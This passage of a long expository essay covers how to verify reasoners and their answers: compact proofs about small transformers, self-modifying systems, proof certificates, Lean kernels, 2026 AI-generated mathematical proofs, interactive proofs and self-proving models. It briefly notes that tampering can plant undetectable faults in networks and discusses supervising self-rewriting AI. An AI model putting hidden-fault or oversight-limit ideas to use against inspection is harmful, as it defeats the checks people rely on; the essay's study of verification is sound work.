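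Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer and about 8,300 adjustable numbers. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

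A compact proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that the program's result is correct for any network of the same design. Running the program on a particular network proves a minimum accuracy for that network. The simplest such program tries every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations. Gross and colleagues wanted a good guarantee with much less computation, by using what they knew about how the networks work.

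They found that the networks attend far more to larger numbers and then copy the number they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. They also proved that a network of this design gives the right answer for an input if it does so for all of certain simpler inputs, each containing at most three different numbers. For the input 50, 12, 7, 30, the simpler inputs contain 50, because it is the largest number, and end in 30, because the last position has a special role. They may also contain 12 or 7, but not both. The program therefore only needs to check the simpler inputs.

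| What the proof does | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also avoids going through every set of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Does the same with cruder estimates of sums | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplifies how the network assigns attention and treats the last number | 2 million | 28.3% |

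The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee gets weaker. A proof has to use the worst case for anything it does not calculate exactly. If it does this separately for two parts of the network, it may allow for a combination that can never happen. When Gross and colleagues replaced several of the network's tables of numbers with simpler approximations, each approximation was close, but the combined worst-case error quickly built up to orders of magnitude more than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

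Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained differently how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation. With their own explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, about three times as fast as trying every input. Their program takes an explanation as an input, but the minimum accuracy it calculates is correct even if the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation can only weaken the guarantee, so nobody has to trust the person who supplied it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is.

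In both studies, people had to write a new proof for each type of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate this step for a language model with 33 million adjustable numbers that writes simple stories. It uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in all the model's layers as a combination of a few features. The proof estimates how far this description could be from the model's real activity. The possible error at each layer is the previous layer's error times the most that the layer could magnify it, plus any new error the layer adds. If every layer could triple an error, ten layers could multiply it by about 59,000. The method gives meaningful guarantees within some layers but none for the whole model.

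Other recent work attempts less than a proof about a whole network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a mechanism inside a network keeps working when the input changes slightly, and tries this on one layer of the language model GPT-2. The guarantees get looser as networks get wider, and they apply only near the inputs tested. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) looks for good estimates of accuracy instead of guaranteed minimums. For a network with 10 adjustable numbers, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 in a handful of operations, where random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples. The largest network ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 adjustable numbers. ARC has not yet managed to understand one with 432, which finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers.

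Compact proofs are thus a long way from proving that a large network is sound. Even a perfect version of the method would need an exact definition of a right answer. This is easy to give when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but no program can recognise every true statement of arithmetic. A guarantee that 95% of answers are right also doesn't show which ones are wrong. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, someone who tampers with a network can plant some faults that no efficient inspection can find.

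### Reasoners that rewrite themselves

A proof about a program may not hold after the program changes. Gumbau Mezquita therefore distinguishes checking a system as it is now from knowing in advance that it will still be safe after it modifies itself. He accepts that we can check one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, although this may take far too long. But he argues that no algorithm can determine whether a safe system will stay safe, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee.

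He represents self-modification as an update rule, a program that takes the code of any version and produces the code of the next. He proves that, for certain update rules, no procedure can determine for every program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. His own example shows that this does not follow. In it, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input. The update keeps the program's output for 0 and makes it run forever on everything else. No updated program is safe, so if we know that the current version is safe, we also know that the next one is not. The only undecidable question is whether the current version is safe.

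A different example does support a claim of this kind. Suppose a program is "safe" if it outputs 0 when given 0, and after each update the new version does with every number n what the old version did with n + 1. The next version is then safe exactly when the current one outputs 0 when given 1. No procedure can determine this for all programs, or even just for those that are safe now. Like Rice's theorem, this limit applies to a single procedure for all programs. It does not rule out a proof about one particular system and the changes it will make.

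Such a proof can cover a system that never stops changing. Suppose the first version of a program multiplies numbers of up to ten digits and outputs "don't know" for anything longer. Each new version handles numbers twice as long as the previous version did, by splitting them in half, using the previous version to multiply the pieces, and adding up the results. If the first version is always right, a short induction proves that every later version is right too, even though no two versions do the same thing.

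Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply to a system that can make only certain kinds of changes, but he points out that this restriction reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. Another option is to let the system adopt a new version only with a proof that it is safe. The system would then have to reject some safe improvements for which it could not find a proof. By Löb's theorem, it also could not prove in general that whatever its own theory proves safe really is safe, so the people relying on it would have to trust that theory for other reasons.

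Gumbau Mezquita also considers having a second system supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on, and argues that the last supervisor always lacks a guarantee. This resembles Alexander's result that a chain of endorsements always ends in a reasoner we must trust for some other reason. But Gumbau Mezquita assumes that every adequate supervisor must be able to rewrite itself, and a supervisor could instead be a small, fixed program that checks proofs.

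He rejects weaker supervisors because he thinks any verifier that finishes in finite time can examine only part of a system's behaviour, so the system could misbehave on an input the verifier never sees. This is true of a verifier that only tests outputs, but one that reads the code can prove something about every input. In the multiplication example, a single proof by induction covers numbers of every length.

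## Can each answer be checked without trusting its source?

A soundness proof covers every answer a reasoner will ever give, which is more than most people need. Someone with a single answer may be able to check just that answer, and then its source hardly matters. A *certificate* is extra data, delivered with an answer, that lets a simple procedure confirm it.

### Factors and odd cycles

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, because it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding the factors was hard, but anyone can check the multiplication with pencil and paper. The check would prove just as much if the factors had come from a habitual liar or a machine nobody could inspect. No source could use this method to make a prime number pass as non-prime, because no two smaller whole numbers multiply to give a prime.

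Factors certify only the answer "composite". If the box answers "prime", its failure to find factors doesn't prove the answer, since its search may not have been thorough. Primes need a different kind of certificate, which Vaughan Pratt described in 1975.

A second example has certificates for both answers. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. To two-colour it, we make each point red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If this is possible, a colouring proves it. If not, the certificate is an odd cycle, a closed path through an odd number of points. Suppose lines join A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, and E back to A. If A is red, then B must be blue, C red, D blue and E red, but then the line from E to A joins two red points. Starting with blue fails in the same way. To check the certificate, we only confirm that the five lines exist.

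Every graph that cannot be two-coloured contains an odd cycle, and an algorithm can find one. It colours a point red, its neighbours blue, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on, starting again in any separate part of the graph. It either finishes with a valid colouring or finds a line between two points of the same colour. In the second case, it can trace both points back to where their paths first meet. The two paths are equally long, so together with the line they form an odd cycle.

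Computer scientists call a program that delivers a certificate with every answer a *certifying algorithm*. A bug may stop the program from producing a valid certificate, but a correct checker will still reject any wrong answer. George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to untrusted software in 1996, under the name *proof-carrying code*. The recipient publishes safety rules, for instance that a program must not write outside its own memory, and the supplier sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys them. The recipient's computer works out from the program what must be proved, then checks that the supplied proof proves it. If somebody alters the program on the way, the check will usually fail. If it passes, the altered program still obeys the rules.

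Certificates can be enormous. The logician Jeremy Avigad describes a search by Heule, Kullmann and Marek for a way to colour the whole numbers from 1 to n with two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. Their program found a colouring for n = 7,824. It found none for 7,825, but a bug could have produced the same result. So they devised a format for proving that the search had been exhaustive, in a form other programs could check. The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

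Some true answers have no certificate. If a program stops, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, since we can run it for that many steps and see that it stops. But no sound checker can accept a certificate for every program that never stops, because we could then solve the halting problem by running a program while searching for its certificate.

### What a proof assistant checks

A formal proof is the most general kind of certificate. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes it as a proof checked exhaustively, generally by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In 1998, Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and declared themselves 99% sure that it was correct, according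 to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to produce a version a computer could check.

People using a proof assistant can find a proof by any method, including guesswork, automated search and language models. The software expands the result into elementary steps, and the kernel checks that each step follows by one of the permitted rules. As long as the kernel works, a fault in the search tools can't cause an invalid proof to be accepted.

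Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagines that somebody hands over computer files and claims that they prove Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, an internal model at the AI company Anthropic produced a proof of the theorem in September 2026, written in Lean, a widely used proof assistant.

Pollack divides the problem into "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A machine can answer the first question by determining whether the files contain a valid derivation. He suggests using a separate checker that only verifies explicit steps and is short enough to read and understand. The reader then believes the proof because she understands the checker. This helps only if the checker is simpler than the proofs. Pollack repeats a remark by J Moore that NQTHM, an early prover, was for some time longer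 than all the proofs it had checked, so reading the proofs would have been better.

No machine can determine whether the formal statement means what people intend, because the intended meaning is informal. The reader has to read the statement, all the definitions it depends on, and any assumptions, though she can skip the proof. Suppose a file defines a "prime" as any odd number greater than 1. A kernel would correctly accept a short proof that infinitely many pairs of "primes" differ by 2, and someone who read only the last line might think the twin prime conjecture had been proved.

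Unproved assumptions can also enter a Lean proof through the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, or through a statement that the author declares as a new axiom. When OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no "sorry" and took this to mean that every step was fully verified. Checking for "sorry" doesn't reveal added axioms, so a reader also needs to see the full list of axioms, which Lean can print.

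She must also trust whatever displays the statement. Pollack points out that the checker works on an internal representation while people read text on a screen. If the two don't correspond, she may approve a statement that the kernel never checked. She also has to trust the compiler, the operating system and the processor, though Pollack worries less about these than about the checker itself. He thinks it unlikely that a fault in them would make a checker accept a bad proof, and incredible that the same error would occur on independent machines.

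Pollack concedes that machine-checked mathematics depends on empirical knowledge of the physical world, but thinks that ordinary mathematics does not. The difference seems smaller than he suggests, because a person who reads a proof relies on her memory and attention. Pollack himself remarks that everyone has believed a proof and later found an error in it.

### Faults in kernels

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), another post by Buzzard, links to a post-mortem from August 2026 on a soundness bug in Lean's small kernel, which Lean's website says "guarantees absolute correctness". A soundness bug could let the kernel accept a proof of something false. Other proof assistants have had similar bugs. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues report an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, since renamed Rocq.

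A kernel bug makes an earlier proof wrong only if its author hit the faulty case, which people rarely do by accident. An automated search that keeps whatever the kernel accepts is more likely to hit it, so past experience with human authors may be too reassuring.

Running several kernels reduces this risk. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that people have written versions of Lean's kernel in different programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. But agreement between kernels doesn't prove that they are right. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier* says that when every system checks the others' work, "Either they're all wrong or all right". They could all be wrong if the logic they share is inconsistent, and then only a soundness proof from some other theory would help.

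### The OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported on 29 November that about 42% of the main results had a formalisation.

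The warning proved right within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one, which also invalidated a construction the other two used. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised fourteen more. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but he told Scientific American that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he worries mainly about those without Lean verification.

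Lean code does not guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked either. Buzzard, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 of the theorems as having Lean code. In around 38 of these cases (about 13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI described the files only as code that accompanied the papers and never claimed that every file covered its paper's main theorem, so a reader who assumed this from the words "with Lean code" would be the one making the mistake.

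Buzzard recommends asking four questions about such a claim: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. On 12 November he wrote that nobody had yet systematically checked OpenAI's collection in this way.

OpenAI's best-known result raises a different problem, which is whether a written proof matches its Lean version. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* a proof that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. It published both a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they do not correspond. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the closest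 Lean lemma is weaker because it needs five. Elsewhere the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument.

They give a much simpler example. Suppose we want to show that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since it equals −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn the faulty proof into Lean, it wrote a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the theorem, but the original argument was still wrong.

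Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen accepts that the Lean code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters if we only want to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the paper, because Lean has not checked that lemma. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose in general is harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a method that works for every text, but a person can still compare one short theorem with its formal version.

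Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes where the fluid-equations problem stood in late November. On 11 September the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI is not claiming the prize. Its proof relies on an outside force that pushes the fluid, which Clay's rules allow. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed a breakdown with no outside force, but nobody else could fully check their claim because they had not yet released a file of numerical data for a key step.

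Even a correct certificate may teach people very little. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes mathematicians who believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct but have learned almost nothing from it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports a similar case, a later OpenAI result that a theory underlying particle physics is mathematically well defined. Five physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean matched the problem and accepted the result on 10 November, but said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Their procedure is close to the one Pollack recommended in 1997.

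### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude and released it the same day as the fluid paper. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and no person has read all of it. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

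The statement was the easiest part to check. Alpöge did not write it, because Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the 17 million lines proved exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several kernels, or proof checkers, accepted the proof, including one written in Rust that took about 28 minutes. Two of the checkers have soundness proofs relative to set theory. The checkers ran on a plain export of the proof, so any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not interfere with them.

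Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company that employs Alpöge and makes Claude. A reader who for that reason doesn't want to rely on his log alone can run the checks herself, because he published the files. The fastest check takes under four minutes on a large enough computer. Dozens of people had already compiled the code. The prize decision is still a long way off, because Clay will consider a solution only after two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians.

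None of this requires trusting Claude or knowing what it assumes about mathematics. Readers must still trust Lean's logic, which is somewhat stronger than ZFC. But for the Riemann hypothesis, as for Goldbach's conjecture, even a reader who doubts some of Lean's axioms needs to believe only that the axioms are consistent.

### New axioms

The same would be true of Alexander's simulated civilisation. If its inhabitants proved Goldbach's conjecture from PA, the programmers could check the proof and ignore every axiom the inhabitants had typed into the monolith, because a checked proof depends on the checker's axioms, not the reasoner's.

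The monolith, however, asks for axioms. Suppose the fifth entry in L is a statement X that ZFC can neither prove nor refute. A certificate for X would be a proof of X from axioms the programmers already accept, and if those are the axioms of ZFC, there is no such proof. The inhabitants could certify that X implies some other statement, but that is no reason to believe X. If X contradicted ZFC, a derivation of the contradiction would show that X and ZFC cannot both be true. No comparable derivation could show that X is true, so any grounds for accepting it would have to be something other than a certificate.

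### Proofs that are too long

Even when our own axioms prove a statement, the proof may be too long for anyone to check. In 1936 Gödel announced that a stronger theory can shorten proofs of statements that a weaker one already proves. For any computable function f, even one that grows much faster than 2ⁿ, some such statement has a proof of length n in the stronger theory but no proof as short as f(n) in the weaker one.

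Gödel counted the steps in a proof and published no argument for his claim. In 1971, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave a short argument that counts symbols instead. Let T be a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, and let A be a new axiom that T does not prove.

1. Since T does not prove A, T with "not A" added is consistent. No program can decide which statements this enlarged theory proves.
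2. For any statement S, T with A added has a very short proof of "A or S", because A is an axiom.
3. T alone proves "A or S" exactly when T with "not A" proves S.
4. Suppose that some computable function f limited the difference, so that whenever both T and T with A prove a statement, and the stronger theory's proof has n symbols, T has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. To find out whether T with "not A" proves S, a program could measure the short proof of "A or S", calculate the limit, and look through all of T's proofs up to that length.
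5. By step 1 no program can do this, so there is no such function.

Statements like "A or S" are contrived, because the stronger theory proves them for an uninteresting reason. In *A Curious Inference* (1987), Boolos gave a more natural example with five premises about a function f and a property D.

- For every n, f(n, 1) = 2.
- For every x, f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
- For every n and x, f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
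- The number 1 has property D.
- If x has property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion, that f(5, 5) has property D, looks obvious because D passes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on. But f grows very fast. The first three premises make f(1, x) equal to 2x and f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ. The next function, f(3, x), is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. Then f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

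In first-order logic, "every" ranges only over objects, here the numbers. The obvious derivation applies the last premise once for each number up to f(5, 5). There are shortcuts, but Boolos showed that any derivation in a standard first-order system still has at least as many symbols as an exponential tower of 65,536 twos. A tower of only five twos has 19,729 digits, so nobody will ever write out such a derivation.

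Second-order logic also allows statements about every set of objects, and then the proof fits on about a page.

1. Call a number reachable if it belongs to every set that contains 1 and that contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Then 1 is reachable, and if x is reachable, so is x + 1. So 5 is reachable.
2. By the last two premises, the things with property D form a set of this kind. So everything reachable has property D.
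3. Call n good if f(n, x) is reachable for every reachable x. The number 1 is good, because f(1, 1) is 2, which is reachable, and each further step only adds 2.
4. If n is good, so is n + 1. The first value, f(n + 1, 1), is again 2. If f(n + 1, x) is reachable, then f(n + 1, x + 1) is f applied to n and a reachable number, so it is reachable because n is good.
5. So every reachable number is good, including 5. It follows that f(5, 5) is reachable and has property D.

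A person who accepted only first-order derivations from the five premises could have a perfect checker and still never see a certificate for this conclusion. Mathematicians avoid the problem because they already accept axioms about sets, and the short proof can be formalized in ZFC or Lean. But by the speed-up theorem, the same problem arises between ZFC and stronger systems. With their extra axiom X, the inhabitants might prove in a page something whose shortest proof in ZFC is impossibly long. The programmers could check that the result follows from ZFC and X, but to believe it they would have to trust X or, for a statement like Goldbach's conjecture, at least trust that X is consistent with ZFC.

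## Can questioning replace reading the whole proof?

When a proof is too long to read, a reader may still be able to question whoever claims to have one. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim by answering questions that the verifier chooses partly at random. According to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced the idea in 1985.

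Suppose a prover claims that two networks of points and lines, G and H, are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. No known method always gives a short proof of such a claim. The verifier can instead secretly toss a coin to choose G or H, copy that network, randomly rename the copy's points, and ask the prover which network she copied. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from the names, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so any prover has to guess and is right half the time. A prover making a false claim therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly in all of 20 rounds.

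*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the two standard requirements. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with high probability against every possible prover, including one that has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the verifier works. The verifier therefore needs no information about the prover's axioms, code or motives.

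The small probability of error comes from the verifier's coin tosses and is not the probability that an accepted claim is false. If only one in a million of a prover's claims were true, about half of the claims that survived 20 rounds would be false, so the verifier would need more rounds.

### The sum-check protocol

Sum-check lets a verifier confirm a total without adding up all the numbers. It uses arithmetic modulo a prime, which keeps only the remainder after division by that prime, so 103 becomes 2 modulo 101. For example, a prover might claim that the values of the polynomial g(x, y) = x + y + xy at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) add up to 5. The values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, so the claim is true, but the verifier can confirm it by computing only one value of g.

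1. The prover sends 3X + 1, which should equal g(X, 0) + g(X, 1).
2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 4 = 5, as claimed. She picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and calculates 3 × 7 + 1 = 22. The prover now has to show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 22.
3. The prover sends 8X + 7, which should equal g(7, X).
4. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 7 + 15 = 22, as required. She picks another random number, say 3, and calculates 8 × 3 + 7 = 31.
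5. She works out g(7, 3) = 7 + 3 + 21 = 31 herself. The two results match, so she accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 6. In each round the verifier accepts only an expression of the form aX + b, because g contains no higher power of x or y. The values of the prover's first expression at 0 and 1 must add up to 6, so the prover can't send 3X + 1 but might send 4X + 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, which here is at X = 0, so these two will almost certainly differ at a randomly chosen value. At 7, the false line gives 29 instead of 22. The prover then has to defend a second false claim, that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 29, perhaps by sending 15X + 7. At 3 this gives 52, but the verifier calculates that g(7, 3) is 31 and rejects the claim.

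A prover with a false total passes only if it gets a lucky challenge in at least one of the two rounds. The chance of this is at most 1 in 101 in each round, so it is at most 2/101, or about 2%, overall.

Sum-check works because polynomials spread errors. Someone who spot-checks a list of a million numbers with one wrong entry will probably miss the mistake. But two different lines modulo 101 disagree on at least 100 of the 101 possible challenges, so a single random challenge is very likely to expose the difference.

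The prover must not know the challenges in advance. If it knew that the first challenge would be 7, it could claim a total of 6 and send 34X + 87. Modulo 101, the values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 6, and its value at 7 is the correct one, 22. The prover could then answer honestly in the second round, and the verifier would accept the false total.

With 100 variables instead of two, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ values to add, or about 10³⁰, but the verifier would need only 100 rounds and one value of the polynomial. If no variable is raised to a power above one, the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most 100/p, where p is the prime. The prime must also be larger than any possible total, because otherwise two totals could leave the same remainder. If every value is 0 or 1, a 40-digit prime is large enough, and it makes the probability of accepting a false total at most one in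 10³⁷.

We can use such totals to settle questions in logic. If we write 1 − x for "not x" and xy for "x and y", a logical formula becomes a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The total is the number of ways to make the formula true, so a total of 0 shows that the formula contradicts itself. The polynomial may now contain higher powers, so the verifier has to allow for them and use a large enough prime.

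To show with this method that a formula has no solutions, the prover must be able to count solutions, which computer scientists believe is much harder than telling whether there are any. An honest reasoner might know that the formula has no solutions and still lack the computing power to convince the verifier this way.

### What a weak verifier can confirm

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs with one prover cover exactly the problems in PSPACE (*State of the Art Report*, 2023). A program can solve these problems using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, though it may take an enormous amount of time. For example, a prover could convince a verifier that White can force a win within a hundred moves in some complicated board game, even though a written proof might have to give White's reply to every possible line of play.

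The theorem also implies that one prover can never convince a weak verifier of an answer that an ordinary program couldn't have found with enough time. This is because a program with modest memory can go through every possible conversation and work out the best chance any prover has of being accepted.

Several provers can achieve more if they can't communicate, because the verifier can compare their answers, like a detective who questions suspects separately. According to *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024), László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that such provers can convince a weak verifier that an exponentially long solution exists. The solution could be a proof in ZFC with 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, far too long for anyone to write out.

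In *MIP\*=RE* (2020), Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues went much further by letting the provers share entangled particles. Entanglement doesn't let the provers send each other messages, but it lets them coordinate their answers in ways that classical physics does not allow. This helps dishonest provers, but it also lets the verifier set harder tasks. Ji and colleagues proved that such provers can convince a weak verifier of membership in any computably enumerable set, but not in any other kind of set.

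The set of programs that halt is one example. *The Aldous--Lyons Conjecture II* (2025) describes a version in which the verifier turns a program into a game for two provers. The provers have a strategy that always wins if the program halts, but they win at most half the time if it never does. The verifier's work depends on the program's length, not on how long it runs. The theorems of ZFC are also computably enumerable, so in principle two entangled provers could convince her that Boolos's conclusion about f(5, 5) has a first-order proof from his five premises, even though nobody could ever write out the proof.

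No similar protocol can confirm that a program never halts. A strategy that won more than half the time could serve as a certificate that the program never halts, and, as explained earlier, some programs that never halt cannot have one. The theorem also doesn't provide a practical method, because no computable function of the program's length bounds the entanglement the provers might need.

### Checking a program with its own answers

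The verifier does not need a prover more powerful than the program she wants to check. *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra* (Dumas and Kaltofen, 2018) describes Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's *program checker*, which runs after a program has given an answer. The checker either certifies that the program is correct on that input or declares the program faulty, and it may query the same program further.

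For example, suppose a program determines whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. If it outputs "different" for G and H, the checker can have it compare G with randomly renamed copies of G and of H. If G and H are in fact the same, the program can't distinguish the copies of G from the copies of H, so it will give a wrong answer about half the time. If the program outputs "same" for G and H, the checker can use it to match up their points one by one and then test the match. Answers to questions like these can be good evidence even though, as we saw earlier, a program's claim to be reliable counts for little.

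Dumas and Kaltofen point out that such a checker may take longer than the original calculation, since it can run the program many times. For multiplying matrices (square tables of numbers), Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster test in the 1970s. To check a claim that A times B is C, the verifier picks a random column v of 0s and 1s and tests whether A(Bv) = Cv, without ever multiplying A by B. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while the test takes at most three million.

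If C is wrong, each trial misses the error with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D be the difference between AB and C, and suppose its entry in row j and column k is not 0. Once the other entries of v are fixed, changing the kth entry from 0 to 1 changes the jth entry of Dv, so at least one of the two choices reveals the error. For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). The correct product has rows (2, 3) and (4, 7). If C has an 8 in place of the 7, a trial misses the error when v is the column (0, 0) or (1, 0) and detects it when v is (0, 1) or (1, 1). Twenty independent trials reduce the probability of missing the error to less than one in a million.

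Freivalds' test needs only the claimed product from the prover. For other matrix calculations, Dumas and Kaltofen use a short exchange in which the prover commits to an answer, the verifier sends a random challenge and the prover replies. They can also remove the exchange by calculating the challenge from a cryptographic digest of the question and the claimed answer. Anyone can then check the result later, but a cheating prover can keep trying false claims until one produces a challenge it can pass. A 2% probability of error would be useless here, because about 50 attempts might be enough. The probability has to be tiny, and the digest has to be unpredictable, which is an unproved cryptographic assumption.

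### Training a model to prove its answers

A trained model that is accurate on average may still be wrong about a particular question. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training *Self-Proving models*, which prove to a fixed verifier that each answer is correct.

A simple case needs only one message. Suppose the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. The model answers 53 and adds that 53 = 212 − 159. The verifier confirms that the subtraction is correct and that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be greater than 53.

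Soundness depends only on the verifier, so it holds for every input and every model, while the model's ability to prove its answers is a property only on average across inputs. If the model convinces the verifier on 96% of inputs, and the verifier accepts any wrong answer with probability at most 1%, then at least 95% of the model's answers are correct. The user can also discard any answer the verifier rejects, which the compact proofs described earlier don't allow.

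The published version, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), describes two ways to train such a model. The model can learn from records of conversations that the verifier accepted, or it can practise with the verifier and learn from its verdicts through reinforcement learning. Both methods need a sound verifier from the start, so people must already know how to prove answers of the relevant kind. *iSMC* (2026) works in a field where this is possible. It adds interactive proofs to a model checker, a tool that explores every state a hardware or software design can reach.

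Other systems prove only that a computer ran a particular calculation. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) applies sum-check to a transformer. The provider must commit to the network's numbers before the first challenge, and 22 checks of matrix calculations then cover each block of the network. A separate party does some of the work on rounding, and the full guarantee assumes that this party does not collude with the prover. A successful proof shows that the answer came from the agreed network, but the answer may still be wrong.

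In principle, someone with enough computing power could run the simulation and use a proof of this kind to convince Alexander's programmers that its inhabitants typed a certain axiom. The programmers would learn part of L without running the simulation themselves, but they would have no more reason to believe that the axiom is true.

### Debate between two provers

Sum-check requires an exact mathematical claim, but people may want to know something less exact, such as whether every passage of a long legal contract is sound. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the classical results don't carry over to a computation that consults human judgement or the web. Shamir's method turns every step of a computation into algebra, which nobody can do with a human judge.

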